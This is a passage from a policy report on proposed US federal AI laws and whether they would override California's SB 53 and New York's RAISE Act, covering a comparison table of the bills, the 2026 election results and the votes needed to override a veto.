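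Even without preemption, California and New York could choose to accept federal incident reports in place of their own, because the FRONTIER Act's broader definition and 72-hour deadline would probably meet their equivalence test. Its audit requirement could also satisfy Illinois's stricter test.

| Proposal | What would happen to SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Federal duties on developers | Duration |
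| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House framework, March | Nearly all overridden | Few | Not specified |
| Blackburn's draft, March | Mostly overridden | Yes | Permanent |
| Great American AI Act, June | Mostly unenforceable | Yes | Three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Frozen or mostly overridden, depending on "new" | Yes | Permanent |
| Trahan's revision, November | Stricter parts survive | Yes, expanded | Text not released |

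### The elections and the end of the session

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and will hold the Senate 56 to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The poll included no question about preemption, and many of those voters may have been thinking about electricity bills.

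A bill that simply removes state laws is very unlikely to pass under the new majority. Senate Republicans would need 16 Democrats to reach 60 votes, up from seven in 2025. Democrats will also choose which bills the House considers, and some have plans of their own. Lieu, who rejected the June draft, wants developers to maintain a way to shut down their systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further and pause advanced AI development until Congress sets up a safety agency. Crowell & Moring lists Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, among the incoming House members. His platform includes federal transparency rules, independently verified safety standards and whistleblower protections.

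A strong federal law with a floor would also be difficult to pass. President Trump can veto it, and he has reportedly ruled out federal regulation of AI. If every representative and senator voted, Congress would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override him:

290 − 259 = 31 House Republicans, and 67 − 56 = 11 Senate Republicans

Some Republicans support frontier rules and co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, but the version they signed on to overrode state laws. In the obvious compromise, Trump would accept federal duties and Democrats would accept a federal ceiling on state rules, provided the duties were stronger than the states'. Trahan moved away from that bargain after the elections, and a Democratic House would have less reason to return to it while the states keep legislating. Democrats also gained full control of six more state governments in November, which will probably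 lead to more frontier bills.

The outgoing Congress could still have added preemption to the annual defense bill, as Republican leaders considered doing in 2025. At the start of December 2026, the AI provisions lawmakers were circulating for that bill concerned exports of advanced chips to China, and none is known to have preempted state laws. If both chambers do not pass the FRONTIER Act before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, two days after the RAISE Act takes effect, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
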